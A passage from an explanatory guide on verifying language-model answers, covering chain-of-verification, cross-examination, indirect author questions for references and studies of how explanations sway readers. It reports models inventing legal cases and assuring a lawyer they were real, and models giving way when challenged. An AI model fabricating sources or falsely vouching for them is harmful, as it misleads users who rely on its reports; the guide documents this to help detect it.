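The study also doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct. A model that misdiagnoses heart disease because it gives too much weight to age can faithfully explain how it uses age, and an observer can then predict its next misdiagnosis.

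### What unfaithfulness costs a checker

An unfaithful explanation of a wrong answer still has to contain a false statement or a faulty step. Cox and colleagues saw both when they altered language models' internal activity to push them towards wrong answers. One explanation included the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and others went from true facts to a false conclusion.

A failed check is therefore still useful. The claim that 13 × 745 = 9677 is false whether or not it influenced GPT-4's answer, and a user who spots the error knows that the explanation given does not support the answer.

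A passed check loses much of its value, because a model may have chosen its reasons to fit the answer. Take the invented 100 answers from the first section, 20 of them wrong, and suppose the model now writes neater explanations, which remove three-quarters of the flags from both groups:

| | Original explanations | Neater explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 12 | 3 |
| Correct answers flagged | 4 | 1 |
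| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 75% | 75% |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 8 of 84 (10%) | 17 of 96 (18%) |

A flagged answer is as likely to be wrong as before. But an answer that passes the check is now almost as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one, which has a 20% chance of being wrong.

When an explanation passes a check, the strength of the evidence depends on what the checker compared. Anyone can confirm the sum of 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, even though Claude didn't use that method. Likewise, a source text that supports an answer does so however the model arrived at it. The evidence is weakest when the checker only asks whether the explanation fits the answer. Claude picked 0.8 as the cosine because it leads to 4, so multiplying 0.8 by 5 doesn't test the answer, and the reader has to calculate the cosine independently. A reader can also ask the model about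 a claim in a fresh context, which separates the claim from the answer it was written to support.

### How explanations affect readers

Even a checkable mistake is no use if the reader doesn't look for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came alone, and others came with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. To get the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, including when it wasn't. Participants ended up agreeing with Theta this often:

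| What Theta gave | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed more with wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Without sources, explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by about 5 points when it was wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so worse ones might not have helped.

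Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the ratings don't show that readers could tell them apart. Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it included one.

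Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Afterwards, 19 participants wrote that they had rejected contradictory responses.

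The 14-point difference is less certain than the general effect of explanations. The researchers used contradictions that ChatGPT happened to produce instead of adding their own, so all of them came from three questions. Those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

Noticing a contradiction can help a reader who follows it up. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT freely while thinking aloud. One asked whether Tesla unveiled its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the two dates give opposite answers. The participant noticed the change, asked three more rounds of questions about the individual facts, and reached the right answer.

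A later experiment compared different kinds of explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, too hard for most of them to solve, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement of the AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and the published figures work out to these approximate rates of acceptance:

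| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |

The figures don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two columns is 21 points for arguments on both sides and also for the full reasoning, and even the one-sided argument widened it from 8 points to 17. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of five or ten points could be due to chance. Still, the group that saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, so asking a model to argue against its own answer is worth trying.

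*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a case where explanations clearly helped. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI's prediction to guide them. Adding the model's explanation raised agreement with correct predictions from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the prediction was wrong, it raised the share of responses that recovered from the mistake from 27.5% to 47.5%, still less than half. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question includes the passage or argument it is about, so a reader can check the explanation against it. Theta's users couldn't do that with a bare claim about lungs or mammals.

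## Turning an answer into separate verification questions

When GPT-4 claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, a separate question about 13 got the right answer from it. *Chain-of-verification* uses separate questions to check every claim in an answer. The model drafts an answer, writes verification questions about it, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft to match those answers. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). It needs no source text, so its only added evidence is the same model's answers to differently posed questions.

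### Running the procedure

1. Ask the question as usual and keep the answer as a draft.
2. Give the model the question and the draft. Ask it to list the draft's factual claims and to write a question that tests each one.
3. Put the questions to the model in a fresh context, without the draft.
4. Compare each answer with the claim it tests, and mark the claim as consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent.
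5. Give the model the draft and the results, and ask for a new version that keeps only what is consistent.

In step 2, a good question asks for the fact without stating it. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, a good question is "When did the Mexican-American War start and end?"

"Partly consistent" in step 4 is for claims with several details. For a draft's claim that Donald Trump was born in Queens in 1947, the answer "Queens, on 14 June 1946" would support the place but not the year. The answer also has to be about the same event as the claim, or the comparison produces a false contradiction, as in the paper's example about Texas.

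Dhuliawala and colleagues ran the method on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023 that wasn't trained to follow instructions, so their prompts had to include worked examples of each step. With a current chatbot, plain instructions are enough. Their prompt for step 5 shows the model its draft, followed by the verification questions and answers under the words "From another source". Those answers come from the same model, but the wording may help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's.

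Rewriting can also make an answer worse. *FactCorrector* (2026) reports a comparison in which every competing correction method made answers less factual. A user should therefore compare the new version with the draft and treat any claim not in the draft as unchecked.

### An example: politicians born in New York

Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the steps with a request that ChatGPT got wrong, for politicians born in New York City. The draft list began with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Each name implies a claim about a birthplace, so each gets a question:

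| Claim in the draft | Verification question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton was born in New York | Where was Hillary Clinton born? | Chicago, Illinois | Inconsistent |
| Trump was born in New York | Where was Donald Trump born? | Queens, New York City | Consistent |
| Bloomberg was born in New York | Where was Michael Bloomberg born? | Boston, Massachusetts | Inconsistent |

The final list drops Clinton and Bloomberg, keeps Trump, and continues with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

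When the researchers reworded their request for the list, ChatGPT named Clinton and Bloomberg again, so comparing the two lists would not have revealed these errors. They showed up only when the question was about one person.

The questions check only the claims they cover. The draft also described Clinton as a former secretary of state and Bloomberg as a former mayor, but no question covered those descriptions. Questions about the listed names also can't reveal a politician whom the draft left out.

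### What the model can see while it answers

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions of the method, which differ mainly in what the prompt contains when the model answers the verification questions. The call counts below include one call each for the draft, the questions and the rewrite, except that the joint version writes and answers the questions in a single call.

| Version | What the model can see when it answers | Calls for *n* questions | Calls for 10 questions |
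|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, all the questions and its earlier answers | 3 | 3 |
| Two-step | All the questions and its earlier answers | 4 | 4 |
| Factored | One question | 3 + *n* | 13 |
| Factor and revise | One question | 3 + 2*n* | 23 |

The factor-and-revise version makes extra calls for step 4. In each call, the model sees one claim from the draft with its verification question and answer, and judges whether the answer agrees with the claim. The other versions have no separate comparison, so the model has to notice contradictions while it rewrites the draft.

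Hiding the draft matters because a model tends to repeat what is already in its context. In a test from *MoE-Context* (2026), a model that could see its earlier wrong attempt copied the wrong value in 26 of 30 cases. With the attempt hidden, it did so in 5. In all 5, the model had written itself a note about the failed attempt that included the wrong value. When the notes were hidden too, the model never copied the value. A verification question that repeats a claim can leak it in the same way.

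Telling the model to ignore or check its draft is a weaker remedy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution and told them to verify it before solving the problem themselves. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 51.9% without the wrong solution to 17.5% with it. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1% on these problems, but it fell by six points on another set. In another test, open models still did worse on most tasks when the prompt said that the solution was wrong.

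*AhaPro* (2026) found that removing the earlier reasoning of two newer models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, made them 32 and 39 percentage points less likely to stick to a wrong answer on picture puzzles. But they found the right answer only slightly more often, and they made more mistakes on puzzles they had previously solved.

Pasting the draft into a new chat and asking for a review is a different check, because the model still sees every claim. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. Reviews in a new session found 27% of the errors, compared with 28% for reviews in the session that produced the text. Reviews in a new session raised somewhat fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session did clearly worse than one in a new session.

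A fresh context doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models retry questions about medical images that they had answered wrongly, without seeing their first answers. The questions were no easier the second time, and in 79.0% of cases the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it.

### Why the questions are easier than the draft

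Chain-of-verification depends on the verification questions being easier than the original one. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on lists like the New York one. About 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

A likely reason is that the two tasks call for different associations. To continue a list of politicians born in Boston, the model needs names that fit both conditions, and any famous politician is a plausible next name. To say where one person was born, it needs only a single fact, which texts about that person often give in their first line. The model had learned many birthplaces that it did not use when writing the list.

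The model's roughly 70% accuracy on verification questions also limits the method, because a wrong verification answer can remove a correct name.

### The 2023 results

The researchers compared the versions on four kinds of task:

- 56 requests for lists by profession and birthplace, with answers from the database Wikidata.
- 55 harder lists based on Wikipedia categories, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam.
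- 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year.
- Biographies, scored with FActScore, a program that splits a text into single facts and has a language model check each one against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of facts that pass.

For the lists, the table gives the share of listed items that were right. The paper calls this precision, but it measures the accuracy of the lists rather than the precision of a check. For the short answers, the table gives F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that the model gave.

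| Task | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists by birthplace | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Harder lists | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Several short answers (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Every version improved on the draft, and hiding the draft worked better than leaving it in view on all four tasks. Asking each question in its own prompt was not clearly better than asking them all together in one fresh prompt. Explicitly comparing each answer with its claim produced the largest single gain on the biographies, raising the score from 63.7 to 71.4. Without this comparison, Llama often wrote evidence against a claim but didn't correct the claim.

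The biography scores are only approximate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared FActScore's verdicts with those of people who could search the whole internet, and the two agreed on only 70% of facts. FActScore often marks a true fact as wrong because the subject's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. So some of the "wrong" facts that chain-of-verification removed were probably true.

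### Open questions and yes/no questions

A verification question can ask for a fact or ask the model to confirm one. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, it correctly answered 29 July 1957. When they asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. It also correctly said that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Washington, D.C., but when asked whether he was born in Boston, it agreed and then named a Washington hospital as his birthplace.

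They compared the two kinds of question on the harder lists:

| Verification questions | Right items, joint | Right items, factored |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, from a fixed template | 13% | 16% |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 15% | 19% |
| Open, written by the model | 15% | 22% |

Among the model-written questions, open ones did better than yes/no ones only in the factored version. This fits the idea that a yes/no question introduces the draft's claim into the fresh context. In the joint version, the model already sees the whole draft, so a yes/no question reveals nothing new. With only 55 lists, however, these small differences could partly be chance.

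The researchers' explanation, that the model tends to agree with whatever the question states, doesn't hold for models in general. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models legal questions in several wordings. In English, GPT-4o picked the option equivalent to "no" 1,265 times out of 3,394 when it had to choose between two named options, but answered "no" 2,145 times when the same questions asked for a yes or a no. All five models shifted towards "no" in English, while German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

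A yes/no answer is hard to interpret because the question's wording can push the model toward either answer. It is also more likely than an answer to an open question to match the draft by chance.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) cites earlier work in which true/false and multiple-choice formats gave a clearer signal of a model's confidence than open-ended text. These formats suit software that can read the probability of each option, but a person in a chat window sees only the chosen option and learns more from an open question.

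### What the gains cost

A higher share of correct facts doesn't mean that the reader gets more of them. In the two-step version, the lists by birthplace changed like this, on average:

| | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| After verification | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The average list shrank from about three and a half names to one, although Wikidata has around 600 right answers to a typical request. More than a third of the right names disappeared along with three-quarters of the wrong ones.

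If we count each dropped name as a flag and assume no new names were added, the check had a recall of 77%, a false-alarm rate of 36% and a precision of 92%. As with the groundedness check, precision would be lower on better drafts. If only 10 of 100 names were wrong, a check with the same recall and false-alarm rate would drop about 8 wrong names and 32 right ones. A better model should also answer the verification questions better, which would lower the false-alarm rate. But the better the draft, the more a user loses by deleting every name that fails.

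In the biographies, multiplying the FActScore by the average number of facts gives approximate counts of right and wrong facts:

| | Facts | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

After factor and revise, the average biography had 3.8 fewer wrong facts and 0.5 fewer correct ones. The method may have corrected some wrong facts, but it lost more correct facts than it gained this way. Most of the gain from 55.9 to 71.4 came from deleting facts. Explicit comparison made the deletion more selective, leaving fewer wrong facts and more correct ones than the factored version.

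The short-answer questions are an exception. After verification, 50% of the model's answers were right, up from 40%, and it gave 46% of all the right answers, up from 38%. Deleting answers can't raise the second figure, so verification must have led the model to add or correct some.

Since the biographies got shorter, some of the gain might come from length alone. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5% of the facts were right at 100 words and about 90.5% at 500. They attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it has learned well. But verification selected what to delete much better than a fixed length limit did. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut biographies written by Llama 2 to ten sentences, the score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. Someone who needs only the main facts can still start by asking for a short answer, which takes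 a single call to the model.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a method that replaces a model's low-confidence claims with more general, higher-confidence ones instead of deleting them. For example, a birth date that fails verification might become a decade, which keeps some of the information.

### How many questions, which claims and which model

A complete check needs a question for every claim, or about 17 for the average draft biography above. A user who can't ask that many should start with the claims that would change what they do next, and with names, dates and numbers, because these have short answers that are easy to compare. Software can also decide how much checking each claim gets, including whether to look for outside evidence. The method in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* does this by estimating how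 sure the model is of each claim.

Using the same model to write the draft and answer the verification questions can work, because answering a narrow question is a different task. *VeriHarness* (2026) adds that several attempts at the same task can expose specific conflicting values for the model to investigate. But a model tends to accept its own mistakes. When Jin and colleagues had their six models judge wrong answers without knowing their source, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

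A second model helps if it is a good enough reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the texts found a combined 42.7% of them, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model.

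A second model can also share a persistent error with the first, so agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation. Song cites an analysis of a public leaderboard in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The price per call is rarely an obstacle. *CoVer* (2026), a system for checking claims against conflicting evidence, averaged 5.3 calls per request at an estimated cost of about $0.006. Over thousands of answers, revising selectively can save many calls. *MemMend* (2026), which answers questions about past conversations, revised only some of its answers and made 938 revision calls, compared with 2,493 for a more thorough alternative that scored slightly lower.

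Time may matter more, especially with models that already reason at length. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* that chain-of-verification and similar methods added little to the accuracy of such models and made them slower. Someone typing prompts by hand needs only four for the two-step version: one for the draft, one for the questions, one in a new chat for all the answers, and one for the rewrite. If they compare the answers with the draft themselves before the rewrite, they can add the explicit comparison that helped most in the biographies without using another prompt.

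## Asking follow-up and indirect questions

A verification question asks for a claim again, but a follow-up question can ask about something else that must be true if the claim is true. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that named Edmund as the second oldest of the four Pevensie children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. The follow-up questions asked for the children's birth order and ages, and then for the second name on the list. If that name isn't Edmund, the model has contradicted itself.

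A good follow-up question is one that the model would probably answer differently if the claim were false. To test the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, a model generated a question about whether Affleck was known for directing any films. A "no" would contradict the claim, but a "yes" would add little support, because he could have directed other films and not this one.

### Asking who wrote a source

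References show the difference clearly, because a real book or paper has authors whose names the model may have learned. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked a model about a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered yes when asked directly whether the paper existed. The researchers also asked indirectly, by asking who wrote it, several times in separate sessions. One answer was Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, another was Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, and a third was Mark Braverman and three others. No name appears twice, so at most one list can be right.

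A model can say that a paper exists just because the title sounds plausible, but it usually can't name the same authors every time unless it has learned them. The idea comes from police interviewing, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask what a suspect was holding rather than whether he had a gun in his right hand.

To test both kinds of question, the researchers had each of six models list five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics. They counted a title as invented if a search for the exact words found nothing. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the worst model, a mid-sized Llama 2, invented 76.7%. The researchers then scored every title in two ways:

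- **Direct:** Ask ten times whether the title exists, and take the share of answers that are "yes". They tried three wordings.
- **Indirect:** Ask three times for the authors, have the same model estimate the overlap between each pair of lists, and take the average.

If two author lists match and the third shares no names with them, the three overlaps are 100%, 0% and 0%, and the indirect score is 33%.

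The measure of success was the probability that a real title scores higher than an invented one, so random guessing would get 50%. For GPT-4, the indirect question reached 87.8% and the best direct wording 88.7%, so neither had a clear advantage. The indirect question did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model, though none of the checks worked well on the smallest Llama 2.

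The indirect question fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also wrongly flag a real paper if the model learned its title but not its authors.

A newer study repeats the original request instead of asking about authors. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and looked them up in three scholarly databases. Between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) had no confirmed match. Those rates depend heavily on how close a match has to be, and a looser rule puts them between 9.3% and 23.8%. Under the strict rule, these shares of references turned out to be real:

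| How often the reference appeared | Share that were real |
|---|---|
| In one of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| In two or three runs of the same model | 88.9% |
| From only one of the ten models | 16.5% |
| From two models | 87.4% |
| From three or more models | 95.6% |

More than a quarter of the references that appeared in only one run were real, so it is better to look up a reference that doesn't reappear than to delete it. Agreement between closely related models is probably weaker evidence that a reference is real, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more of their references than most pairs did.

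Web search doesn't remove the need for these checks. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) required models to cite sources over several turns of conversation about law, research, medicine and programming. The best setup tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

### Mata v. Avianca

In a well-known court case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, directly asked ChatGPT for cases that supported the opposite view, and it made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited the cases without reading any of them.

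According to *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel, the judge, couldn't find several of them either. He ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

Schwartz asked the chatbot directly, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He also asked, "Are the other cases you provided fake". It answered that they were real and that he could find them in the same databases. He gave the court conflicting accounts of when he asked these questions.

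ChatGPT's replies were consistent with each other and with the filing, so they gave no sign of trouble. Yet the text of the *Varghese* opinion contradicted itself:

- It begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight.
- It says that the plaintiff filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7 of the US code, and later refers to his Chapter 13 bankruptcy without explaining the change.

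Castel wrote that reading just the opening passages would have shown *Varghese* to be "internally inconsistent and nonsensical". Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as a precedent.

A careful reader could have caught all of these problems without a database, but catching other errors required outside information. The invented *Miller v. United Airlines* dated United's bankruptcy petition to 4 December 1992, which is consistent with everything else Castel quotes from the opinion. He found no public record of a United bankruptcy around that time, and noted that the airline appears to have filed in 2002.

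The direct question failed because a "yes" contains no details to compare. The opinion contained names, events and legal steps that had to fit together. If Schwartz had asked in several new sessions who the plaintiff was and what had happened to him, he might have received different answers. He had also searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, which was stronger evidence than any consistency check could give. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

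The problem has grown since then. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) count more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23% of its case citations, but the later GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%.

They also built a checker that searches legal databases and tested it on passages with planted errors. With GPT-5, it caught 84.4% of the errors. Its combined score for precision and recall was 55.0%, which implies a precision of about 41%, so more than half of its flags were false alarms. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to find in free sources.

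### Cross-examination by a second model

Reading an opinion closely works only if it is long enough to contain contradictions. If the claim is one sentence, the checker has to get the model to say more. Cohen and colleagues automated this with two roles, an *examinee* that makes the claim and an *examiner* that questions it. One model can play both roles with different prompts.

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions to test it.
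2. The examinee answers them one at a time.
3. The examiner reads the answers and decides whether to ask more. Questioning stops when it has no more questions or after five turns.
4. The examiner judges the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When questioned, it named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner asked more about Hymenaeus and then rejected the original claim.

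The researchers used about 1,000 questions from each of four sets. LAMA and PopQA cover simple facts about people, places and things. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains questions from real users. The table gives results for ChatGPT in both roles, with three examinations per claim and a majority vote. For comparison, it includes the recall from just asking ChatGPT whether it was sure. The false-alarm rates are approximations derived from the other published figures.

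| Question set | Wrong claims | Recall of "Are you sure?" | Recall of cross-examination | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 25.2% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 3% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 17.9% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 4% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 29.1% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 14% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 35.7% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 15% |

Cross-examination caught at least twice as many wrong claims as "Are you sure?" on every set. Precision hardly changed between sets, but the false-alarm rate was about five times higher on PopQA than on LAMA. Most flags on PopQA were still right because so many of its claims were wrong, but precision would fall to about 38% if only 10% of claims were wrong. Some false alarms may come from the rule in step 4, since ChatGPT gave no clear verdict in 14.8% of its examinations.

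The benefit of the later rounds of questions is less clear. The researchers report that GPT-3's recall fell by 6 to 10 points without follow-ups, but they compare this version with the majority vote over three examinations. Those three examinations differ because of their follow-up questions, so removing the follow-ups also removes the benefit of voting. Compared with a single examination, the version without follow-ups lost one point or less in the combined score for precision and recall on three of the four sets, and about four points on PopQA. A user with limited time may therefore gain more from repeating the whole examination than from extending it.

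Cross-examination fails when the examinee's false answers fit together. Researchers read examinations in which the examiner had accepted a false claim, and in about 80% of them the examinee had also given false answers during the questioning. In one, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked again, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. Both answers are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each.

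A question about a different property could still have exposed this mistake. For any solid of this kind, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. If the model had correctly given 12 edges and 8 faces, its answer of 8 corners would have made the total 4.

### Newer ways of questioning an answer

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives a model restatements and negations of its answer, each separately, and counts how often it rejects a restatement or accepts a negation. For example, a model that answers that baseball is Japan's most popular sport should accept "The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball" and reject "Baseball is not the most popular sport in Japan".

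Follow-up and indirect questions can reveal an error that repeated questioning misses. In a legal example, ChatGPT gave much the same false answer nearly every time, so SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, gave it a suspicion score of only 0.1 out of 1. The new method scored it 1.0. With the small model Mistral-7B, the new method had a combined score for precision and recall of 0.435, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT. That is a large improvement, but the new method still missed many errors, raised many false alarms or both.

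Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) use a method closer to chain-of-verification in *Consistency Is the Key*. Their program sends the model a separate question about each name, number or other key fact in its answer. In their example, a model wrote that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, but when asked for the years it gave 1978, 1986 and 2022. The program flags mismatches like this, and also flags a matching answer if the model's probabilities show low confidence.

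They tested it on two small open models and scored each method by its average precision as it flagged more answers. With Llama 3.1, the program scored 0.66 on one set of short questions, compared with 0.54 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT. On biographies, SelfCheckGPT scored higher, with 0.92 to the program's 0.86. Targeted questions are therefore not always better than fresh samples of the whole text.

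Longer conversations offer another signal. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, continued conversations to 20 answers and used a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity how doubtful each answer was. They then looked for the sharpest spike in these scores:

spike = max |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

Here S(k) is the score of answer k. Consecutive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give a spike of 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives zero. In tests on a small Llama model, the average spike was more than twice as large when the first answer was false. In the transcripts, the model often switched between opposite positions after a false first answer, which explains the larger spikes.

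Ordinary users can't see the scores, but they can notice when a model reverses its answer. A neutral question such as "When did that happen?" tests an answer better than "Isn't that wrong?", because models often abandon a position when a user challenges it, whether or not it was right.

### Questions that create false contradictions

A reversal can also come from a badly written question. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the questions more reliable by basing them on the exact statements in a model's explanation. Their program breaks the original question and the explanation into *triples*, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. It looks for triples that share a term, has a language model turn them into yes/no questions, and records the answer a consistent model should give.

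They used questions from a test for social bias. In one, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner was donating items for auction and a Sikh guest was handing out flyers, and the model had to say who was giving. It explained that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, and then chose the Sikh guest. The program produced questions such as these:

| Triples | Follow-up question | Expected answer |
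|---|---|---|
| Jewish person – was – donating items; donating items – is – giving items | Does donating items mean that the Jewish person is giving items? | Yes |
| Donating items – is – giving | Is donating items giving? | No |
| Sikh person – was – handing out flyers | Is a Sikh person who was handing out flyers giving? | Yes |

The first two expected answers conflict. The "yes" follows from the explanation, and the "no" presumably follows from the model's choice of the other guest. A model that sensibly answers yes to both questions is flagged for the second answer, even though that answer agrees with its explanation. The fault is in the original response, where the explanation doesn't support the choice.

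To judge the questions, eight people marked them from 0 to 4. Full marks required a clear yes/no question that could reveal a contradiction, along with the right expected answer. The best version wrote two questions for each of 20 starter questions, which makes 40 attempts:

| | Best version of Cross-Examiner | Best version using only a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 60 |
| Full marks | 18 (45%) | 23 (38%) |
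| Flawed question or expected answer | 10 (25%) | 33 (55%) |
| Failure, with no question or no expected answer | 12 (30%) | 4 (7%) |

Software can easily detect and discard failures, but flawed questions are a bigger problem because they look usable. Of the questions Cross-Examiner did produce, 64% got full marks, compared with 41% for the language model alone. Asking for more questions at once made the results worse. The samples are small, and the marks measure the quality of the questions, not how many wrong answers they would catch.

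One of the worked examples in the researchers' prompt shows how a false contradiction can arise. In its triples, a woman was smiling, smiling can be a sign of flirting, and flirting is attractive. The resulting question is "Does the woman smiling imply that she is attractive?" A model could accept every triple and still answer no, because the question replaces "can be a sign of" with the stronger "imply". If the checker treats only yes as consistent, it will wrongly report a contradiction.

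Before asking a follow-up question, a user should write down the expected reply and find the words in the original answer that require it. If no words require it, a different reply doesn't contradict the answer. The question should keep words such as "can", "usually" and "some", because without them it tests a stronger claim than the model made.

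## Writing date checks and running them in code

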